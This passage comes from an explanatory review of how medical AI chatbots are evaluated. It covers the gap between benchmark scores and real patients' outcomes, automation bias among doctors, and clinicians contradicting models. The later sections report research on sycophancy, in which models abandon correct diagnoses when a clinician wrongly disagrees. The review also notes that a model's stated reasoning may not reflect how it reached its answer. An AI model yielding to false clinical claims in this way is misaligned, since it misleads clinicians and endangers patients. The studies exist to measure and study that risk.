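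The 95% average for the models alone also calls for some caution, because an answer counted as correct if any one condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a chatbot can name several. If the models gave longer lists when working alone, as seems likely, part of the gap between 95% and 34% reflects the length of the lists rather than the quality of the judgment.

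Disposition, the choice of what to do next, avoids this problem because everyone had to pick one of five options, and the gap there is much smaller. A participant who copied GPT-4o's choice every time would have been right in about 65% of cases, and one who copied Llama 3's in about 49%. Llama 3's lead over its users was not statistically significant. The models themselves often chose the wrong disposition, so better communication could have helped only to a limited extent.

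### Where the right answers disappeared

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could check whether the chatbot had mentioned at least one relevant condition. GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases (interval 59.5 to 71.9), Llama 3 in 67.0% (60.9 to 73.1) and Command R+ in 73.2% (67.5 to 78.9). These figures are well below the models' results with the complete scenario, but about twice the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In some conversations, then, the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition, and in others it mentioned one but the participant did not name it.

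Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. In a conversation about gallstones, the user left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

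Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two participants described the brain haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o in almost the same terms, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. It correctly told the other, who had added that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Sudden onset is a real clue to a haemorrhage, so the first user bears some responsibility for leaving it out. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the advice to lie down was poor even given what the first user had reported.

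The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, the chatbot first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation with a user in the UK, a chatbot recommended both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

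Several users also relied on closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot that answers only that question may never mention a more serious possibility. One user deliberately held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. Some users handled the chatbot's errors well. For example, when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

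Users did only slightly better than chance at picking correct conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct (interval 32.3 to 35.9), so users choosing among them at random would have been right about 34% of the time. Of the conditions users then wrote down, 38.7% were correct (36.3 to 41.4).

Two-thirds of the conditions users saw were wrong, and they had no obvious way to tell which, so it would be harsh to blame them for ignoring good advice. The count also includes every condition that appeared in a reply, because the researchers used GPT-4o to extract them all. A passing mention of meningitis, or a mention of it as unlikely, counted the same as urging the user to have it checked. The transcripts therefore show that the chatbot often named the right condition, but not how often it advised users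 to take that condition seriously.

The doctors in the nephrology trial had an easier choice because they only had to decide between their own diagnosis and one fixed suggestion, and they had the training to do so. Members of the public had to guide the conversation themselves, and the chatbot gave them several suggestions of mixed quality.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers normally test a medical chatbot on benchmark questions, and increasingly on simulated patients, before people use it. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results. They added these comparisons after preregistration to help interpret the trial.

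The researchers selected 236 licensing-exam questions from the MedQA benchmark that mentioned a condition from the doctors' lists, which gave each scenario its own set of questions. They then compared each model's score on those questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model on the same scenario. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 pairs. The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy in all 30 for naming conditions and in 26 for disposition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%.

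The higher exam scores are unsurprising, since multiple-choice questions and conversations differ in difficulty. The more damaging finding is that the scores mostly did not rise and fall with what users achieved. If they had, the benchmark could have been useful even if it ran 40 points too high everywhere. An exam question presents the relevant facts in order and includes the right answer among the options, so a model can do well without being able to ask about a missing symptom or make a recommendation stand out. In *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025), Rebecca Payne, the trial's clinical lead, compared medical exams to a driving theory test, which people can pass without being safe on the road.

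This comparison used few questions for some conditions. There were six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a single question could change a score by 10 to 17 points. A question could also be included because it mentioned a condition, even if the task was not to diagnose it. Scores this noisy would correlate poorly with almost any measure. In the trial, these exam scores did not predict what users achieved, but a larger and better-matched set of questions might predict it somewhat better.

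The researchers reran the trial with GPT-4o simulating patients in place of the participants. Using instructions based on those in CRAFT-MD, they told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the scenario in everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. The simulated patient talked to one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in all.

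The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases (interval 55.2 to 66.2) and chose the right disposition in 57.3% (51.7 to 62.9), both well above the results of real participants using the same chatbots. The simulated patients' choices also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten runs ended in the right disposition or all ten ended in the wrong one, whereas real participants given the same scenario disagreed with each other.

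An average that is too high could again be tolerable if the simulation identified the scenarios that people find difficult. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each model relating the simulated patients' accuracy to the real participants' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that an extra 10 points for the simulated patients went with an extra 10 for real people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

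| Slope (95% interval) | Naming a condition | Choosing a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.33) | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 (−0.46 to 0.12) | 0.31 (0.00 to 0.62) |
| Command R+ | −0.01 (−0.52 to 0.50) | 0.20 (−0.18 to 0.58) |

The simulation did not predict how accurately real users named conditions. Bean and colleagues call it weakly predictive for dispositions, which may slightly understate its value. The simulated results were nearly all 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means that real GPT-4o users were about 33 percentage points more accurate on the scenarios the simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. That would be useful to know before releasing a chatbot. But with only ten scenarios, the true difference could be from 8 to 58 points, and for Command R+ there may be none.

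The simulated patients did too well, possibly because their instructions told the model to simplify its language but didn't make it forget details such as where the pain is. Language models are also good at summarizing a text they are given, so the model probably kept the medically important details even while playing someone who doesn't know which details are important. One model with one set of instructions played every patient, so the simulated patients also varied much less than 1,298 people do.

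Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers who led the trial, argued in a University of Oxford announcement (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new drugs have to go through clinical trials.

### Dividing the gap into steps

In the trial, accuracy in naming conditions fell from 95% to about 34%. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's data to estimate how much of the fall happened at each step. It starts from the benchmark, which assumes that a doctor writes the query, the model receives it in a single message, and the model's answer is final. It then drops these assumptions one at a time.

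| | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written query, one message, model decides | 95% | |
| Patient-written query, one message, model decides | 83% | 12 |
| Patient-written queries over several turns, model decides | 64% | 19 |
| Real users decide | 34% | 30 |

In this scheme, the evaluation–deployment gap is the sum of the losses from the separate assumptions (12 + 19 + 30 = 61 points). Raman and colleagues give no intervals for the steps. Their 64% is slightly below the 65.7% to 73.2% that Bean and colleagues report on the closest measure, so the individual figures are best read as approximate.

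Patients leave things out, but the models still reached 83% when given a single message in the patients' own words. The larger loss came with the move to several turns. This is surprising, because further turns give the user a chance to add what was missing. Raman and colleagues don't explain it. Possible causes in the transcripts include closed questions that narrowed the chatbot's reply and wrong answers added after a correct first one. A model may also name more conditions when it receives a message and a direct request for a diagnosis than when it is chatting with a user.

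Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions into two kinds according to the data needed to check them. A task assumption concerns the conversation: who writes the queries, and whether there is one message or several. Researchers can check it by collecting real conversations and testing whether the prompts and replies follow the same distribution as those in the benchmark. An outcome assumption concerns what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the user acts on the answer. Researchers cannot check it from prompts and replies alone, so they have to observe what users do. In the example, task assumptions account for 31 points of the 61-point gap and outcome assumptions for 30, and Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of it.

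How the 31 points divide between the two task assumptions depends on the order of the steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researchers had introduced several turns first and kept the doctors' complete description. A model that already has every fact should lose little from further conversation, so accuracy might fall only from 95% to 90%. Switching to patients' own words would then lower it to 64%. The turns would account for 5 of the 31 points instead of 19, and the patients' wording for 26 instead of 12. The split changes because several turns reduce accuracy more when the opening message is incomplete.

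Raman and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the total for the task assumptions stays the same whatever the order. That holds only if the users' decisions come last. On their figures, users kept 34 of every 64 correct answers, or about 53%. If users had read the model's answer to the complete scenario and kept the same 53%, accuracy would have dropped from 95% to about 50%. The outcome assumptions would then account for 45 points and the task assumptions for only 16. Users might well keep more of the correct answers if those answers were clearer, so this calculation is no more definitive than theirs, but it shows that the "about half" figure depends as much on the chosen order as on the data.

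Their main argument, which doesn't depend on that fraction, is that even a benchmark that reproduced patients' conversations perfectly would measure only what the chatbot wrote. It wouldn't measure what patients do next, which their health depends on.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues make two practical proposals. The first is a BenchmarkCard, a short document that would accompany a benchmark and state its assumptions. The benchmark's designers fill in their part once, and anyone thinking of deploying a model then compares the answers with their own setting. A condensed version of the card for Bean and colleagues' standalone test follows.

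| Question | In the benchmark | When patients use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced doctors | Patients describe their own symptoms |
| Do the cases contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Patients may omit or misreport some of it |
| One message or several? | One | Several |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The user |
| What does the score measure? | Whether the model is right | The real outcome depends on whether the user adopts the answer |

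The second proposal is staged evaluation, which puts the cheaper checks before the expensive ones.

1. Test the model on a benchmark, then use the card to find where the benchmark and the intended use differ.
2. Collect the data needed to check the task assumptions, such as a sample of messages from real patients.
3. Measure how much accuracy drops on these data, and improve the model until the drop is acceptably small.
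4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance, and look for existing evidence on each.
5. Run behavioural studies or randomised trials for the important ones that remain uncertain.

For a chatbot like those in the trial, the last stage would measure how often people follow its recommendations. If they nearly always do, the quality of the recommendations is a fair guide to the result. Otherwise, researchers have to score users' decisions directly or change the product so that more users act on good advice, for example by adding reminders. The same stage would catch measures that are misleading substitutes for a medical outcome. In a study by Abaluck and colleagues, for example, health workers judged notes written with AI help to be better but did not direct tests to the right patients any better.

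One objection is that all this is obvious, since everybody knows that patients are not doctors. Raman and colleagues reply that practitioners may know about a difference without knowing how much it matters, or whether it matters more than another. That is true, but a BenchmarkCard doesn't show how much each difference matters either. That information came from the step-by-step analysis, which was possible only because Bean and colleagues had already run a large trial. A more modest use of the cards is to stop a hospital or a regulator from mistaking an exam score for evidence about patients, though Raman and colleagues concede that nobody has yet tested whether they would.

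Staged evaluation has a practical difficulty at the second and third stages. Researchers can collect patients' opening messages once and give them to every new model, but they can't reuse the rest of a conversation, because what a patient writes next depends on what the chatbot has just asked. Testing a new model over several turns therefore requires either new participants or simulated ones, and simulated participants were poor substitutes in the trial.

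### Healthy participants and older models

The participants acted out symptoms from a script, as The Decoder pointed out, and this could have distorted the results in either direction. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts without reading a description, can answer an unexpected question about the pain, and has more reason to take care than a participant paid £2.25. But the participants had an accurate description of the illness in plain language, with every necessary fact included. Real patients may fail to notice a symptom or misjudge when it began, and they may be frightened. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests only after chatbots succeed in tests like this one.

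The fact that participants were acting is a weaker objection to the comparison between the groups. The controls worked from the same scripts for the same fee, and they named more relevant conditions than the chatbot users did. Acting could explain that difference only if it hindered people using chatbots more than people using search engines. This is possible, because a chatbot, unlike a website, can ask questions that the script doesn't answer. Acting is a bigger problem for the comparison with the models alone, because the models read the scenario directly.

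The scenarios also covered common conditions whose symptoms many people know. Someone with a rare disease might gain more from a chatbot, because a search engine is less useful to a person who doesn't know what to look for.

The other main objection is that the models were old. Participants used them in 2024, and by the time the paper was published in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and its successors. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether newer models would help real users more. Better medical knowledge alone could hardly make a large difference to naming conditions, because the old models already named a relevant one in 95% of cases. To do that, a newer model would have to ask better questions, suggest fewer wrong conditions alongside the right one, or give clearer advice.

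Some evidence from simulations suggests that models differ greatly in how well they handle a conversation. *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* describes a test with 815 published cases. One AI played the patient, and another supplied examination findings and test results on request. The model being tested had to ask for the information it needed and then choose a diagnosis from a list.

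| | Complete vignette | Conversation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70.9% | 49.7% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.0% | 34.0% | 35.0 |

OpenAI's o1, which is newer than GPT-4o and works through a problem at length before it answers, lost less than half as much accuracy as GPT-4o. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller system trained to imitate one that also reasons at length, lost the most. Progress on complete cases may therefore carry over to conversations for some models but not others. Even o1 named the right diagnosis in only 31.7% of conversations without a list to choose from, but these were hard cases from a medical journal and the patients were simulated.

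The older models had more room to improve on disposition, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer ones on it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The newer models chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of cases with an exam-style prompt and in 70.1% with one that read more like a patient's message. The exam-style prompt told them to pick one of four letters even if they would normally ask a question first. GPT-5.3 Instant, added later, scored 72.9% and 81.5%. The cases and the scale differ from those in the trial, so these figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's 64.7% to measure progress. They do show that a rigid answer format can make a model look worse than it would in a chat. Bean and colleagues also made the models choose from fixed options when testing them alone, so the disposition scores from those tests may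 understate what the models could have told a user.

No members of the public took part in either of these tests, so neither can show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot. Repeating the trial with current models would answer that, but the control group would need some thought. In 2024, AI summaries in search results were still in limited use, and many of the control participants who searched ended up on the NHS website. If a search engine now shows them an AI summary, the control group is using a language model too.

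## Doctors who receive wrong advice

In most of these studies, people lost accuracy mainly by not using good advice. Automation bias, or following a machine too readily, can also lead doctors to miss diagnoses they would have got right alone. Ordinary trials provide little evidence about this, because the researchers do not control what the AI tells each doctor and its advice may seldom be wrong.

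### Measuring the harm

AI tools tend to fail on hard cases, where doctors also do badly on their own. If researchers rely on mistakes the AI happens to make, low accuracy after a wrong suggestion may only mean that the case was difficult. They can avoid this problem by choosing the advice themselves and randomly assigning doctors to see each case with correct advice, deliberately wrong advice or no advice. They can then measure how far correct advice raises accuracy above the no-advice level and how far wrong advice lowers it.

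Measuring the harm from wrong advice requires a no-advice condition, which is easy to leave out. Suppose doctors score 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The wrong advice lowered their score by 30 points if they would have scored 85% alone, but it did no harm if they would have scored 55% alone.

The overall harm from wrong advice depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the invented example below, the tool is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. Doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly without the tool, 80% when its advice is correct, and 40% when its advice is wrong.

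| Advice | Patients | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 630 | 720 | +90 |
| Wrong | 100 | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 760 | +60 |

The net effect is 0.9 × gain − 0.1 × harm, which here is 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points. Wrong advice does three times as much harm per case as correct advice does good, but the tool still helps on average because its advice is usually correct. The harm would have to be nine times the gain to cancel the benefit. If the tool were right only 70% of the time, it would lower the same doctors' accuracy by 2 points (7 − 9). The average also weights all diagnoses equally, so it could be positive even if the 30 patients who lost a correct diagnosis were the ones who needed it most.

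The formula can be rearranged for experiments without a no-advice condition. The difference between accuracy with correct advice and accuracy with wrong advice equals the gain plus the harm, so the net effect of a tool that is right 90% of the time is the gain minus a tenth of that difference. In the example, this is again 10 − 4 = 6 points. Such an experiment can't measure the gain, but it can show that the tool helps only if the gain is more than a tenth of the difference.

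### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and graded them with BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category to show beside each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

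| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three differences are statistically significant. When the suggestions were wrong, the standard deviation (how much individual readers varied) was between 9 and 14 points, so these falls are far larger than ordinary differences between radiologists. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could send a healthy woman for further tests.

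Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the gain from correct ones. An AI that was right 90% of the time would help radiologists on average if its correct suggestions raised their accuracy by more than a tenth of the gap between their accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions. A tenth of that gap is about 6 points for the inexperienced radiologists and 4 for the very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not that they would make this many mistakes at work.

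Wrong advice from humans may have a similar effect. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the same review describes, wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount among physicians who believed it came from an AI and those who believed it came from a human expert.

### Biased predictions for hospital patients

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, and six with an AI prediction. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see the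 predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one, whose errors followed a pattern. The standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 points above the baseline. The biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Both changes were statistically significant. The explanations, which drew on the patients' images, did not mitigate the harm from biased predictions.

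If nine in ten predictions resembled the standard model's and one in ten the biased model's, accuracy would rise by about 2.8 points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 11.3). The gain would disappear once biased predictions made up 28% of the total. These estimates are rough, because a standard model also makes mistakes, and the gain from correct predictions alone is probably larger than 4.4 points. If a biased model's errors always fall on the same kind of patient, rather than at random, those patients could be consistently worse off even while the hospital's overall accuracy improves.

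*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study with 223 health professionals. Their decisions improved when the AI support was correct, but their accuracy fell significantly below the baseline when it was incorrect.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a study of this problem by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers of screening mammograms judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. Cameras tracked where the readers looked.

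The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity on these was 71% without AI and 39% with it, a loss of 32 points. In another 14 cases, the AI had marked a healthy breast as suspicious. The readers raised fewer false alarms on these with AI, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%, perhaps because a mark with a low score reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the AI's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers flagged a suspicious area without AI and two did with it.

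Both changes would also follow if the readers had become more reluctant to flag anything in the second round. The design doesn't rule this out, because all of them did the unaided reading first. The eye-tracking gives some reason to blame the AI, since *Augmentation or erosion* notes that gaze changed only where the AI's prompts were wrong. But the gaze changes were small. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. Less thorough looking is unlikely to explain the whole loss, and some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

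The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong in the test set. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, so the 32-point loss applies to unusually difficult cases. Screening programmes need other evidence to show how many cancers they find or miss with AI.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Training is an obvious remedy. For their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues chose 44 physicians who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

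The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations for all six vignettes. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians graded the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

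| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

A wrong recommendation probably lowered physicians' scores on that vignette by about twice the difference in overall scores. The overall score covers all six vignettes, but both groups received the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would average about 28 points. Even that figure includes physicians who never looked at the recommendation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

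The trial had no group without AI, so the 28 points combine the harm from wrong recommendations with the missed benefit of correct ones. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise average scores if its correct recommendations added more than 2.8 points, a tenth of 28. That doesn't seem hard, since Everett and colleagues found overall gains of about 7 and 10 points with their adapted chatbot, although the doctors and cases were different.

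The doctors in the trial still sometimes followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have followed the errors just as often, or much more often.

Another approach is to warn the doctor about individual recommendations. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a related idea with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also received two warnings. The first stated ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and the second rated the accuracy of each recommendation as red, amber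 or green, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

Physicians who were given the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is promising, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to catch. The researchers invented them, so there is no particular reason why three independent models would make the same mistakes. When a chatbot makes a mistake on its own, other models may well make the same one and rate its answer highly. The physicians may also have trusted the traffic light as readily as others trusted the recommendation, in which case they were following better advice rather than thinking more critically.

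### Explanations and persuasion

An explanation could help a doctor notice where the AI went wrong, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed in an answer rather than choosing from a list. A control group of 24 had no help from a language model, and each of the others saw advice in one of the three formats.

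- A plain answer (24 radiologists) gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- A differential diagnosis (30 radiologists) listed the five most likely diseases in order, with a short justification for each.
- A step-by-step explanation (23 radiologists) set out a chain of reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planting errors. This is more realistic, but the three formats differed in accuracy and in which cases they got wrong. The last column below shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. For the differential diagnosis, it counts only the first disease on the list. The table gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted sound and faulty explanations separately.

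| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% interval) | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first disease, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanation produced a statistically significant gain over no advice. It also beat the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3) and the plain answer by 7.2 (0.3 to 14.2), though the second interval nearly reaches zero. GPT-4 alone outperformed all four groups.

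Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to better checking. They think radiologists who could read the reasoning were more likely to follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. The figures support this when reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis, but not when it is compared with the plain answer, because radiologists matched wrong advice about as rarely with the plain answer as with the reasoning. The study therefore gives no sign that reasoning helped them reject wrong advice better than almost no explanation did, or that it made wrong advice noticeably more persuasive.

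The advantage over the plain answer has more to do with correct advice. GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often, in 91–94% of cases compared with 81–90%. They accepted a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation (94%) at least as often as one with a sound explanation (91%). This suggests that they did not check each step carefully, although some may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves.

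When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still scored higher with step-by-step explanations than with either of the other formats. This advantage disappeared when the researchers included only the cases on which all formats were right or all were wrong. Radiologists then scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the plain answer. Scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right on nearly all of those cases, so this comparison provides little evidence about wrong advice.

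It is surprising that the differential diagnosis failed, since doctors routinely think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so the doctor stops considering anything else. This can explain only part of the result. The first disease was wrong in seven cases, but in three of those the correct one was second on the list, so the radiologists could have chosen it without considering anything else.

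The figures on wrong advice also come from few cases. GPT-4's step-by-step answer was wrong on four, its plain answer on five and the first disease on its list on seven. Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have reached it independently, because a misleading scan can lead both to the same mistake. Estimating how many the advice misled would require subtracting the share of control radiologists who made that mistake without it. The final sample also excludes 42 people who agreed to take part but did not finish. If more people dropped out with some formats than with others, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

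*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. An explanation makes advice easier to verify only if it gives the doctor something to check, such as a feature that should be visible on the scan. Plausible reasoning is not enough, because a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Arguing with a chatbot may also be an unreliable test of its advice, since models often change a correct answer when a clinician wrongly disagrees.

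### Detecting disease after routine use of AI

To overrule an AI, doctors must be able to form a sound opinion without it, and they might lose some of that ability if they rely on it every day. The only direct evidence that *Augmentation or erosion* found on this is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Computer-aided detection, an AI that highlights possible growths on the video, is meant to raise this rate.

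Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced an AI tool for detecting adenomas during colonoscopy but still did some colonoscopies without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after, all by 19 experienced doctors. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

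A loss of skill or attention would explain this, but the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to use AI, and no comparison group carried on without it. Detection might have fallen anyway because of the season, a change in workload or a change in the patients. The last of these is a particular concern because doctors may have begun to use the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The patients examined without AI would then have fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

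Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. The 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they started using the AI, so the results can't show what happens to trainees who have never worked without it.

Even if the decline is real, the AI could increase the total number of adenomas that doctors find. In two randomised trials that the review cites, computer-aided detection raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points while it was switched on. If a centre gained 9 points in examinations with the AI and lost 6 points in those without it, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used the AI in more than 40% of examinations. This calculation assumes that figures from different countries can be combined.

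The rate at which doctors detect adenomas without AI is only an indirect measure of their ability to disagree with it. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone may also overlook more of those that the AI fails to highlight, but Budzyń and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then give both groups the same recordings, including some in which the AI had missed an adenoma.

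## Clinicians who contradict the model

A doctor who disagrees with a chatbot can object and ask again, while one who disagrees with an image classifier can only follow it or overrule it. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with general practice trainees in Germany, who said they typically form their own view first and then use a language model to verify or challenge it. If the chatbot changes its answer to match the doctor's view, the doctor may take that as confirmation. It would be some evidence that the doctor is right if models changed their answers only for good reasons.

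### Testing both directions

The most detailed experiments on this come from Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. They tested three models on 308 questions from MedBullets, a collection of exam-style cases with five answer options each, about as hard as the later parts of the US medical licensing exam. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and two newer ones, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers kept each patient's case fixed and varied a scripted message from a clinician who favoured one of the options. In some experiments the model received the case and the message together, and in others it answered first and received the message in the next turn.

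Research on sycophancy often counts only harmful changes. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), for example, reports 1.2 million trials in which the user's claim was always false. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on that measure, but it would not help a doctor who had spotted a real mistake. Zhu and colleagues therefore used three main measures to test whether a clinician could persuade the model to accept an error and whether one could persuade it to correct an error.

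- The **persuasion rate** is how often the model switches to the clinician's answer when the two had differed.
- The **correct-to-wrong rate** is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons for a wrong one.
- The **wrong-to-correct rate** is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects.

The persuasion rate counts helpful and harmful changes together. It is weighted towards harmful ones because a clinician can propose four wrong options for each question but only one right one.

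### Titles, workplaces and past records

In the simplest experiment, the message gave the clinician's position and chosen answer but no reasons. More senior clinicians were generally more persuasive, although Qwen3.7-plus responded less to seniority than the other two models did.

| Persuasion rate by the clinician's position | Student | Resident | Attending | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
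| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

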